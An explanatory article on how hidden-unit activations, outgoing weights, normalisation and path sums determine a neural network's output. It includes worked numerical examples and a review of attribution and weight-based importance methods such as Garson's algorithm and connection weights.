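# How hidden-unit weights determine which signals reach a neural network's output

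## How a hidden unit reaches the output

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that consists of many small calculations in successive layers. It takes in numbers that describe an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, and produces scores for the possible answers. The calculating nodes between the input and the output are called hidden units, or neurons. Each one computes a single number from the numbers it receives and passes only that number on. A unit's effect on the answer depends on the size of its number, but just as much on the weights that multiply the number on the way out and on what later layers do with the product.

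A hidden unit can be strongly active and carry information that favours a different answer from the network's, yet barely change the output. Researchers have known since at least the late 1980s that this limits what they can conclude from a unit's activity alone.

### Weights, activations and scores

A hidden unit multiplies each number it receives by an *incoming weight*, adds up the products, adds a constant called the *bias*, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function f. The result is the unit's *activation*:

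a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

One common choice for f, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. Training sets the weights and biases through many small adjustments that reduce the network's errors on example data. After training, the weights and biases stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

An *outgoing weight* multiplies a hidden unit's activation before it reaches a later unit or the output. If the activation is positive, a positive weight raises the later unit's input or the output, and a negative weight lowers it. When the weight is near zero, even a large activation has little effect.

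At the output, the network adds up everything that arrives for each option. The sum is that option's *logit*, a score that can be any number, positive or negative. A network that answers only yes or no needs just one logit, z, and the *sigmoid* function turns it into a probability of "yes":

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A logit of zero gives a probability of 0.5, so the sign of z determines the answer. Networks that choose among many options, such as a language model picking the next word from tens of thousands, use the *softmax* instead. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so that the probabilities sum to one.

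Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. Much of the research therefore works with the *margin*, the logit of one answer minus the logit of its rival. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out that this difference equals the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. The margin is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, and a margin of 2 nats means that one answer is about seven times as probable as the other under the model. In the yes-or-no case, "no" in effect has a fixed logit of zero, so the single logit is already a margin.

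### Four units and one answer

In a network whose last hidden layer has four units and whose output has no bias, the units' activations on some input might be 2.0, 1.5, 3.0 and 0.5. Each unit's *contribution* to the logit is its activation multiplied by its outgoing weight. Setting one activation to zero and recomputing the output shows what the network would output without that unit.

| Unit | Activation | Outgoing weight | Contribution | Probability of "yes" without the unit |
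|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | +2.4 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | +1.2 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 3.0 | −0.3 | −0.9 | 0.957 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.94 |

The contributions add up to 2.4 + 1.2 − 0.9 − 0.5 = 2.2. The sigmoid of 2.2 is about 0.90, which counts as a "yes".

Unit 3 is the most active of the four, and it pushes toward "no". Deleting it raises the logit to 3.1 and the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to about 0.957, so the answer stays the same. Unit 1 is a third less active, but deleting it lowers the logit to −0.2 and changes the answer to "no". Ranking the units by activation would therefore put unit 3 first, even though unit 1 has a larger effect on the output.

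If unit 3's outgoing weight changes from −0.3 to −1.2 while all four activations stay the same, its contribution becomes −3.6, the logit becomes −0.5 and the probability of "yes" falls to about 0.38. The other three units contribute a total of 3.1 and unit 3's activation is 3.0, so the answer changes to "no" once the weight falls below about −1.03. Both versions of the network have the same hidden activations on this input, so someone who recorded only those activations could not tell which version outputs "yes".

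A small outgoing weight is one of several reasons why a unit that opposes the network's answer may change little. The unit's effect also depends on how much the other units contribute, which varies with the input. For example, if unit 3's weight stays at −0.3 but a different input drives unit 1 to only 0.1 instead of 2.0, the logit is −0.08, a narrow "no". Deleting unit 3 would turn it into a fairly confident "yes" at 0.69. Unit 3 has the same activation and weight as before, but it is now decisive because the other units contribute less.

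### What a unit responds to and what it pushes for

A neuron's *receptive field* is the set of inputs that drive it. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) introduced the matching term for its connections to later stages, *projective field*, in *Network model of shape-from-shading*. They trained a small network to compute the curvature of surfaces from images of simple shaded shapes. Its units developed receptive fields that closely resembled those of real neurons in the visual cortex, which most researchers took to be detectors of edges or bars. Nobody had connected such neurons with shading, yet the units in this network were computing curvature. Because the receptive fields alone had not revealed this function, Lehky and Sejnowski argued that one must also look at a neuron's projective field.

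In the worked example, unit 3's incoming weights determine its receptive field, and its projective field is the single outgoing weight of −0.3. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) defines a unit's contribution as the two fields taken together, and points out that activations reflect only the receptive field. The paper's image-recognition networks use ReLU, so activations are never negative, and the activity map doesn't show which units lower the output.

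In many language models, a hidden unit's activation can be negative, in which case the unit lowers the score of a word that its outgoing weights favour. Whether the unit raises or lowers a word's score therefore depends on the product of its activation and outgoing weight for a given input. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) studied models with "gated" layers, where a unit's activation is itself the product of two separate readings of the input, and found that nearly half the components carrying a prediction had negative activations.

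A unit's two fields don't determine how much the output depends on it. For unit 3, the output shifted from 0.90 to 0.957, but we couldn't have calculated that shift from its fields alone because it also depended on what the other three units were doing. People easily confuse what a unit detects with how it affects the output. For example, "This neuron detects negation" describes the neuron's receptive field, but not which way the neuron pushes the output or whether the answer would change without it.

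### The same arithmetic in a transformer

The *transformer* is the kind of network behind today's language models. It splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position in the text it computes logits for the next token. Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector, as the layers update it, the *residual stream*. Each layer "reads" from the stream by taking its input through a linear map, and "writes" to the stream by adding its output back. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added.

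Two kinds of component write to the stream. *Attention heads* move information between positions. A head computes a weight for each position up to the current one, takes a weighted sum of what it reads from those positions, and adds a transformed version of that sum to the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs add together. The neurons of the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) also write to the stream, and they are hidden units in the sense used so far. A neuron computes its activation from the stream at its own position, using one set of incoming weights. It has one outgoing weight for each number in the stream, and these weights form its *write vector*. The neuron multiplies this vector by its activation and adds the result to the stream.

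In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each of the twelve layers has 3,072 neurons. This ratio of four neurons per dimension is typical. Elhage and colleagues worked out that, at this ratio, the layers in the first half of a 50-layer model together have about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Many signals therefore have to share the same space.

After the last layer, *final normalisation* rescales the stream to a standard size. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root mean square, σ, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain, γ. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. The model then computes a logit for each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the rescaled stream with that token's vector, U, from the *unembedding* matrix.

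Since the stream is a sum, and since the unembedding is linear, the logits split into one term per component, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out. For a neuron with activation a and write vector c, the contribution to the margin between token y and rival r is

a × [ c · (γ ⊙ (U_y − U_r)) ] / σ

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Everything after the first multiplication sign plays the part of the single outgoing weight in the four-unit example. A write vector that points along the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors gives a large effective weight. One at right angles to that difference gives zero, and the neuron then adds nothing directly to this margin even if it is the most active in the model.

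In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) tested the sum on two language models with three to four billion parameters. For each prompt, they added the terms from the embedding, all the heads and all the MLP layers, and the totals matched the models' margins with a mean error under 0.05 nats.

σ complicates this sum because it depends on all the components at once. The sum is exact for the σ that occurred on that input, but removing some units usually shrinks the stream and therefore σ, which inflates all the logits together. Oskin found that this can make the raw logit of the predicted token a misleading measure of damage, even giving effects of the wrong sign on GPT-2, so Oskin used the margin instead. The margin cancels any shift that all the logits share, but it still scales with 1/σ, so it reduces the problem without eliminating it.

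The standard design adds every layer's output to a single stream with a fixed weight of one. Some newer models instead keep several parallel streams or let each layer take a learned mixture of earlier outputs, and *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) reviews both alternatives. The multi-stream design, called *hyper-connections*, uses additional weights to spread each layer's output over the streams. In the dynamic version, the model computes these weights from its current state, so a neuron's effective outgoing weight varies with the input. *GHC* (2026) reports that several recent large language models have adopted a simplified form of hyper-connections. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability methods assume one stream and so do not apply directly to models with several. Nearly all the evidence about how units reach the output comes from the single-stream design.

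### Direct and total effect

In the four-unit network nothing stands between the hidden units and the output. In a transformer, later layers also read what a neuron has written, and they compute something different when it changes. "How much does the output depend on this unit?" therefore has two answers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, took their definitions from the theory of causal inference. Change a unit's activation from its actual value to some other value, such as zero, and look at the resulting change in the output:

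- The *total effect* is the change when all later units recompute in response.
- The *direct effect* is the change when every other unit stays at the value it had originally.

The *indirect effect* is the effect through the remaining routes. To measure it, one keeps the unit unchanged and sets the downstream units to the values they would have had after the change.

These effects measure the change from removing a unit, so their sign is opposite to that of the unit's contribution. Unit 3 contributes −0.9 to the logit, so deleting it raises the logit by 0.9. The direct and total effects are equal here because there are no later units. They differ in a toy example from McGrath and colleagues, where one unit sends x straight to the output and a later unit reads x and adds −x. Removing the first unit has a direct effect of −x and a total effect of zero.

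The contribution formula above gives the direct effect, apart from the sign and with σ held fixed. One run of the model is enough to compute it for every component. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) stresses that applying the unembedding this way measures only the direct effect, and that measuring the indirect effect requires interventions. A neuron at an earlier position in the text has no direct effect on the next token, because its signal can reach the final position only through an attention head.

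In real models, a component's direct effect on the output can differ greatly from its total effect. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) compared the two for the 45 components with the highest direct effect on multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla, a large language model, and found that they tracked each other "only somewhat". The top two components by direct effect had much lower total effects, while one head in layer 24 had a high total effect, mostly through the later heads that write the correct letter.

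Gao and Gao found the same division between earlier and later layers in a model that learns from examples in its prompt to label sentences with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar". The average margin was 0.68 nats. The heads in the last six layers wrote 0.66 of that directly, the heads in the nine layers before them wrote only 0.14, and the late MLPs subtracted a little. Yet twenty heads, mostly in those earlier layers, were the source of the answer. Gao and Gao made a second prompt by replacing the sentence in one example with a sentence of the other class and keeping that example's label. When they replaced the twenty heads' outputs with those from the second prompt, the margin moved by about 60 percent of the full difference between the two prompts. Only about a third of what these heads wrote went straight to the logits, and later heads and MLPs relayed the rest.

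Removing components can also change the output less than their direct contributions suggest. Oskin removed the strongest direct contributors to a prediction, in groups of 4, 16 and 64, from a twelve-layer model. The predicted token's logit fell by only 42 to 50 percent of the sum of their contributions, because the remaining components computed something different once the others were gone.

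## Why a unit that disagrees may change little

An opposing unit can fail to change the output much for any of six reasons. Its signal may be small, or other units may outweigh it. It may lower every option's score by nearly the same amount. The output may already be so close to certainty that the unit's signal barely changes it. A later unit may block or cancel the signal, or the final normalisation may rescale it along with all the others. Several of these effects often occur together, though each is calculated differently.

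### A small signal, or a large sum against it

A unit with activation a adds

c = a × (w_A − w_B)

to the margin between answer A and rival B, where w_A and w_B are its outgoing weights to the two logits. Either factor can make the product small. An activation of 3.0 with a weight difference of −0.01 gives −0.03, and so does an activation of 0.02 with a weight difference of −1.5.

A unit can make a large contribution against the answer and still be outweighed. If c is the unit's contribution and R is the sum of everything else, the margin is m = R + c. When A wins and c is negative, deleting the unit increases A's margin as long as the other units keep their values, so it cannot change the answer. Strengthening the unit can change the answer once its contribution grows by a factor of more than R/|c|. That factor is about 3.4 for unit 3 in the four-unit example, and it would be about 33 if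 the other units contributed 30 instead of 3.1. Deletion is therefore a poor test of how close an opposing unit came to changing the answer.

With three or more options, looking only at a unit's effect on the winning logit can be misleading. Suppose the logits of A, B and C are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and one unit contributes −0.5 to A, nothing to B and −3 to C. Without that unit, the logits would be 2.5, 1.0 and 3.5, and the answer would change to C. The unit lowers A's logit, but A wins because the unit lowers C's logit by more.

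### Lowering every option together

Adding the same amount k to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because e^(z+k) = e^k × e^z and the factor e^k cancels. A unit that lowers A's logit by 0.9 and B's by 0.8 therefore reduces A's margin over B by only 0.1. If A and B are the only options and their logits were equal before, A's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.475. A unit that lowered A's logit by 0.9 and left B's unchanged would reduce A's probability to 0.29.

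*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) shows that in the extreme case, where a unit has the same outgoing weight to every class, the unit has no effect on any of the probabilities. The paper proposes subtracting a unit's average weight over all classes from each of its weights. This doesn't change the softmax output, and it gives a unit with equal weights a score of zero. However, centring compares a class with the average class, not with its closest rival. Contributions of −0.9, −0.8 and +1.7 to A, B and C already average zero, so centring doesn't change them, and the −0.9 still greatly overstates the unit's effect on A relative to B.

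Even the sign of a unit's contribution to a single logit can be arbitrary. A unit with activation 2 and weights of 0.5 to A and 0.2 to B contributes +1.0 and +0.4. Subtracting 0.6 from both weights changes the contributions to −0.2 and −0.8. Every probability stays the same, as does the unit's contribution to the margin, +0.6, but the unit now seems to oppose A instead of supporting it. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes this problem in heatmaps that show which parts of an image support a class, where a shift in the weights that changes no prediction can turn supporting channels into inhibiting ones. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) avoids this problem by mapping the difference between one class and a competing class, so that the arbitrary shift cancels out.

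### A saturated output

With two options, the probability of A is the sigmoid of the margin, which flattens near 0 and 1. A contribution of −1 that takes the margin from 1 to 0 lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.50. The same contribution lowers the probability only from 0.9975 to 0.9933 when it takes the margin from 6 to 5, a fall about 55 times smaller.

The slope of the curve at probability p is p(1 − p). It peaks at 0.25, when p is one half, and is down to 0.0025 at a margin of 6. Multiplying the slope by the contribution works only for small contributions: it predicts a fall of 0.0025 here, and the true fall is 0.0042. *DeltaTrace* (2026) derives a rule for the softmax inside attention that is exact for changes of any size. For two options it reduces to

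Δp = Δm × ℓ_A ℓ_B / (ℓ_A + ℓ_B)

where ℓ for each option is the change in its probability divided by the change in the logarithm of its probability. In the fall from 6 to 5, ℓ_A is about 0.995 and ℓ_B about 0.0042, which gives the right 0.0042. The rule needs the probabilities before and after, so it accounts for a change and doesn't forecast one.

Even a very large contribution can barely change the output probability where the curve is flat. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), on competing objectives in the language model Llama 2, points out that going from 99 percent to 99.9999 percent takes a rise of 9.22 in the logit. So if an output has a probability of 99.9999 percent, a unit could lower its logit by 9 and still leave the probability at about 99 percent.

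Saturation also hides the effect of supporting units. Shrikumar and colleagues describe two inputs that each add 100 to the sum in front of a sigmoid. Either one alone raises the output from 0.5 to almost 1. Their method, which divides the output's difference from a reference state among the inputs, assigns an input 0.5 when it acts alone and 0.25 when both are present, even though removing one would then change nothing. They recommend measuring contributions to the sum instead, which gives each input 100 in both cases.

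### A later unit blocks or cancels the signal

In a network with several hidden layers, a unit's signal may never reach the output. Suppose a unit sends +1.5 to a later ReLU unit whose other inputs, including its bias, sum to r and whose outgoing weight is −1.2. The later unit's activation is max(0, 1.5 + r), so if r is −1.5 or less, the activation is 0 and the later unit passes nothing on.

- With r = −2, the total is negative and the later unit stays at zero with or without the signal. The effect on the output is zero.
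- With r = −1, the later unit goes from 0 to 0.5, and the effect is −0.6.
- With r = 1, it goes from 1 to 2.5, and the whole signal gets through, for an effect of −1.8.

A signal can also reach the output along two routes of opposite sign. If a unit with activation a connects directly to the output with weight w, and also connects with weight v to an active later unit whose outgoing weight is u, its total effect on the output is a × (w + vu). With a = 2, w = −1, v = 0.5 and u = 1.4, the direct route contributes −2 and the route through the later unit contributes 1.4, for a total of −0.6.

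Signals also cancel at a hidden unit's input, and Oskin found this cancellation much more severe than that at the network's output. In a twelve-layer model, about a dozen earlier components account for ninety percent of the net signal reaching a unit, but when signs are ignored, it takes many thousands to account for ninety percent of the total.

Attention heads can absorb a change through a softmax of their own, which turns a score for each position into an attention weight. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example with three positions whose attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so that the head outputs 1. Knocking out the score of either of the first two positions shifts its weight to the other, which holds the same value, and the head still outputs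 1. Only knocking out both changes the result. In general, the slope of an output z with respect to the score q_j of position j is

∂z/∂q_j = s_j × Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

where s_k is the attention weight on position k and g_k is the slope of z with respect to that weight. If the positions that share the attention supply the same thing, the differences in the bracket vanish. An earlier unit whose signal raises or lowers one of those scores then appears to have no influence, even though the head as a whole matters a great deal.

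### Normalisation as a shared divisor

This example isolates the effect of the shared divisor in the final normalisation by omitting the learned gain and dividing the residual stream by its length, which differs from the root mean square only by a constant factor. The margin is the first coordinate of the result. A stream of (3, 4) has length 5, so the margin is 3/5 = 0.6. If a unit then adds 12 in a third direction, the stream becomes (3, 4, 12). Its first coordinate is still 3, but its length is now 13, so the margin falls to 3/13, or about 0.23, and the probability falls from 0.65 to 0.56.

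The direct-contribution formula gives that unit a score of zero, even though the unit removes more than half of the margin. It cannot change the answer this way, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps them in order, provided no bias is added afterwards. Some neurons in trained language models act mainly by scaling the logits like this.

The divisor also reduces the effect of a unit that does write along the readout. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), including (−1, 0) from an opposing unit. Its length is 5, so the margin is 3/5 = 0.6. If the divisor stayed at 5, deleting the unit would raise the margin by 0.2. But deletion changes the stream to (4, 4), which has a length of 5.66, and this larger divisor cancels almost half the gain, so the margin rises by only 0.11, to 0.71.

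A signal that points along the stream only makes it longer or shorter, and the division undoes that. *READ* (2026), a method for attributing the outputs of a video classifier, therefore drops the part of the readout direction that lies along the stream. That part came to 32 to 44 percent of the readout direction, so the usual formula gives a good deal of credit for rescaling alone. The median block of the network displaced the stream by 23.8 percent of its length, and the first block by 97 percent. A single slope is not accurate enough over displacements that large, so the method averages the slope over the whole displacement.

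In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in the language model GPT-2 small. For every attention head, over 1,000 text sequences, they computed the direct effect on the correct token's logit twice, once with the divisor frozen and once with the divisor recomputed after subtracting the head's output. The two results differed by 49 percent of the average size of the effect. They then replaced every normalisation layer with a fixed linear map, fine-tuning the model as they went, and the difference dropped to zero. The models predicted text almost as well without normalisation as with it, so at least in this family, the shared divisor complicates attribution more than it helps prediction.

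The size of the last hidden state may matter more during training. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) reports that, once the final normalisation is removed, a model can become more confident just by enlarging that state. In its experiments, the logits kept growing unless an extra penalty kept the scale steady.

### Paths through a deep network

In a deep ReLU network, a sum over paths brings weights, opposing routes and blocked signals into one formula. A path starts at an input, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at the output. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, treat each ReLU as a gate that is 1 when the unit's total input is positive and 0 otherwise, and write the output as

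output = Σ over paths (input × product of gates × product of weights)

A closed gate removes every path through it. Biases count as paths that start from a constant unit with value 1. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) extends the formula to networks with skip connections (which carry a signal past a layer) and pooling.

Nobody adds up the paths one by one. Ten inputs and three hidden layers of 100 units already make ten million, and Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, put the number for ResNet18, a common image network, at around 10^53. For a single unit j, the sum can be regrouped, as Balduzzi (2016), in *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games*, shows:

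output = a_j × S_j + (all open paths that avoid j)

Here S_j is the summed weight of the open paths from unit j to the output. It replaces the single outgoing weight in the four-unit network. S_j equals the slope of the output with respect to the unit's activation, so one backward pass computes it. It can be near zero even when the path weights are large, because weights with opposite signs can cancel. S_j also depends on the input, because the input determines which gates are open.

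For example, suppose a unit with activation 2 feeds two later ReLU units, P and Q. Its path weight to the output is −1.0 × 1.5 = −1.5 through P and 0.5 × 1.0 = +0.5 through Q. We compare two network inputs that differ only in what P receives from other units.

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| P receives from other units | 3 | 1 |
| Q receives from other units | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Activation of P | 1 | 0 |
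| Activation of Q | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Output | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Unit's contribution by the path sum | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| Output after deleting the unit | 5.0 | 2.0 |

On the first input, both gates are open and S_j is −1.0, so the unit lowers the output by 2 and deleting it raises the output by 2. On the second input, P's gate is closed and only the positive path is left, so the unit counts as a supporter, although its activation and weights are the same. Deleting it raises the output by 0.5 instead of lowering it by 1, because only this unit was keeping P off, and P switches on without it.

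So the path sum always describes exactly what a ReLU network computed on one input, but it predicts the effect of a change exactly only while no gate switches. Mestre, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2025) state formally in *GLAI* that the network is one fixed linear map across all inputs that share the same pattern of active units. In networks with smooth activation functions, attention or normalisation, the factors that act as gates shift a little with every change in the signal. A path sum built from slopes is then valid only for very small changes, unless one deliberately holds those factors fixed.

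Slopes also miss the effect of switching a unit off. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network with two inputs and a ReLU unit. When both inputs are 0, the unit's activation is 2 and the output is 0.5. Changing both inputs to −1 switches the unit off and lowers the output to 0.1. The slope with respect to either input is then zero, so a slope-based method assigns the inputs no contribution, although together they lowered the output by 0.4.

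In the networks Lakshminarayanan and Singh studied, at least, much of what training did was determine which paths open for each input. They took the gates from a fully trained network, froze them, and trained new weights behind them. The resulting network classified new images about as well as an ordinary one, while networks that used gates from early in training did worse.

### Logit, probability and answer

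An opposing signal can change the margin a lot but the probability very little. It can also change the answer while barely changing either. The probabilities below are for two options.

| Margin without the unit | Contribution | Margin with the unit | Probability of A | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1 | 5 | 0.9975 → 0.9933 | A both times |
| 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.82 → 0.62 | A both times |
| 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.505 → 0.493 | changes to B |

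The smallest contribution in the table is the only one whose removal changes the answer, because the rest of the network was almost evenly balanced. In general, deleting a unit overturns the answer when the unit supports it by more than the whole margin. Many units can meet that condition at once. If ten units contribute +0.05 each and everything else adds up to −0.47, the margin is 0.03, and removing any one of the ten changes the answer, so none of them is the single decisive unit. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a measure that only records whether the top answer changed can attribute the change to whichever contributor happens to cross the threshold and none of it to the others.

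They prefer the margin because components add to it directly, whereas a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the margin can rise either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell. Damage that pushes a model toward random guessing can also look like an improvement if the model had favoured the wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits as well.

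The choice of measure matters most for units that oppose an answer. When an option's logit is already 6 below its rival's, lowering it by another 1 takes its probability from 0.0025 to 0.0009, a tiny change on a scale from 0 to 1. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) argues that measuring probability can miss negative components for this kind of reason. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), on how language models answer multiple-choice questions, uses logits partly because they reveal components that demote an answer. Log-probability avoids this problem when the probability is low, and Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, score neurons by how much they raise it because those scores roughly add up. But log-probability changes little when the probability is already high. Going from 99 to 99.9999 percent takes an increase of 9.22 in the logit but adds only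 0.01 to the log-probability.

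## What the weights show by themselves

A trained network has the same weights for every input, so a score computed from the weights alone describes the network as a whole. The best-known scores of this kind come from work on small networks with one hidden layer, which ecologists and engineers trained on measurements and wanted to explain. These scores rank the input variables by summing over the paths through the hidden units, but they don't rank the hidden units themselves.

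### Two ways of adding up the routes

Let w_ij be the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and v_j that unit's outgoing weight. David Garson's algorithm of 1991, which Goh modified in 1995, takes the absolute size of each product and divides it by the total for the same hidden unit:

share of input i in unit j = |w_ij v_j| / Σ_k |w_kj v_j|

An input's importance is its average share over all hidden units. This average has no sign, so it cannot show whether an input raises or lowers the output, as *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm* notes in the documentation for NeuralNetTools, a package for the statistics language R.

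Olden and Jackson's *connection-weight method* of 2002 keeps the signs and omits the division:

C_i = Σ_j w_ij v_j

When the score keeps the signs of the weights, an input that raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another scores near zero. Kingston, Maier and Lambert prefer this method in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction* because, they argue, using absolute values makes an input with two counteracting routes look more important when it should look less so.

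Garson's formula has another problem, which matters more for hidden units. The outgoing weight v_j cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the share. The NeuralNetTools code performs this division, so a hidden unit with an outgoing weight of 0.001 counts as much as one with a weight of 10.

*Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* shows how much this can matter. The paper trained a network with six hidden units to predict how fast a pair of enzymes removes the colour from a dye. Its inputs were the ratio of the two enzymes, the amount of substrate (the dye still to be broken down) and the amount of product. The printed weights give these shares:

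| Hidden unit | Outgoing weight | Enzyme ratio | Substrate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 15% | 77% | 8% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 13% | 79% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.06 | 22% | 17% | 61% |
| 4 | −0.38 | 4% | 25% | 71% |
| 5 | 0.70 | 12% | 81% | 7% |
| 6 | 12.85 | 60% | 35% | 5% |

Unit 6 has 90 percent of the total outgoing weight, but Garson's algorithm counts all six hidden units equally. The algorithm therefore ranks substrate first with 52 percent, followed by product with 27 percent and the enzyme ratio with 21 percent. A modified version, which multiplies each unit's shares by the size of its outgoing weight before averaging, ranks the enzyme ratio first with 55 percent and product last with 7 percent. The connection-weight scores are 28.0 for the ratio, 10.2 for substrate and −3.6 for product.

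Both versions of the formula are attributed to Garson. *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks* (Mak and Blanning, 1998) credits him with the one that keeps the outgoing weights, while *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks* (Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes, 2021) prints the one in which those weights cancel. A published "Garson importance" is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which formula produced it.

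### When opposite routes do not cancel

Suppose a network has two inputs, A and B, and two hidden units. Input A has path products of +6 and −6 through the two units, and input B has +1 and +1. In each unit, A's share is 6/7, so Garson's algorithm gives A about 86 percent of the importance. The connection-weight method gives A a score of 6 − 6 = 0 and B a score of 1 + 1 = 2.

If the hidden units simply pass on their totals, the output is (6A + B) + (−6A + B) = 2B. Input A has no effect, so the connection weights are exactly right and Garson's 86 percent is badly wrong. Linear networks like this are the case where one can read contributions directly from the multiplied weights, as *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* does for a network with linear activation functions.

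With ReLU units, the output is relu(6A + B) + relu(−6A + B), and the answer depends on where the input lies:

| Input | Units switched on | Output | Effect of raising A by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is above both 6A and −6A | both | 2B | none |
| 6A is above both B and −B | first | 6A + B | +0.6 |
| −6A is above both B and −B | second | −6A + B | −0.6 |
| B is below both 6A and −6A | neither | 0 | none |

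At B = 0 the output is 6|A|, which depends only on A, so A's score of zero is wrong. The two routes from A don't cancel because they are never open at the same time. The connection-weight score is the path sum for a ReLU network with every gate open, and it describes the function correctly only in the first row of the table.

Garson's algorithm orders the inputs correctly in the middle two rows, but only because it discards signs. If A's path products were both +6, A would push the output steadily upward, and the formula would give the same 86 percent.

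A trained network can contain opposing routes of this kind. Mak and Blanning trained a network with three hidden units on the judgments of 36 senior MBA students about whether a firm should launch a new product. One hidden unit favoured a launch when the firm dominated its industry but was financially weak, and another when the firm was financially strong but not dominant. Dominance therefore counted for a launch through one unit and against it through the other, as did financial strength.

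Their remedy is to report a signed score for every route separately:

contribution of input i through unit j = v_j λ_j w_ij / Σ |v λ w|

where the sum runs over all routes and λ_j is the average slope of unit j's activation function over the training data. In the two-input case, if the two units have equal average slopes, A's contributions are +43 percent and −43 percent and each of B's is 7 percent. The total for A is still zero, but a reader can see the two large routes behind it. However, the cost of market development had a high overall score in the product network without making a major contribution through any single hidden unit, so a table of the largest routes can miss an important input too.

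### Biases and inactive units

The slope λ_j also addresses a limitation that Garson's algorithm and the connection-weight method share. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) notes that the connection-weight method ignores all biases and activation functions.

The example network in the NeuralNetTools documentation happens to show what this can hide. It has two inputs and two hidden units, with these weights:

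| Hidden unit | Bias | Weight from X1 | Weight from X2 | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.12 | 1.49 | 0.16 | −0.52 |
| 2 | −0.11 | −0.19 | −0.16 | 0.81 |

If the hidden units use the sigmoid and the inputs lie between 0 and 1, X1 and X2 matter almost equally, even though X1's connection-weight score is more than four times as large (−0.93 against −0.21) and Garson's algorithm gives X1 72 percent of the importance. Unit 1 receives at least 13.12, so its activation never drops below 0.99999 and it sends the output a constant of about −0.52. All the variation goes through unit 2. Raising X1 from 0 to 1, with X2 at 0, lowers the sum arriving at the output by 0.038, and raising X2 from 0 to 1, with X1 at 0, lowers it by 0.032. X1's connection-weight score is misleading because most of it comes from unit 1, which does not respond to X1 in this range.

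A large negative bias has the same effect on a ReLU unit by keeping it at zero. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) doubts for this reason that products of weights will work in deeper networks, since a neuron's outgoing weights reveal nothing about its importance once the neuron is inactive. The formula itself extends to any depth without difficulty. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* gives it layer by layer, starting from the output:

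R_i (layer l) = Σ_j w_ij R_j (layer l + 1)

For a hidden unit, R is the path sum with every gate open, so in a deep network it usually includes many paths that carry no signal on an actual input.

### Tests against known answers

Testing an importance score requires data in which the importance of each input is known. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, criticised an earlier comparison for using field data, where the true importance is unknown. They generated data by Monte Carlo simulation from numerical relationships they had defined, trained networks on the data, and compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true one. The average similarity was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's algorithm, the method ecologists used most, did worst. Only connection weights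 consistently ranked all the inputs correctly; the other methods identified only the first few important inputs or none.

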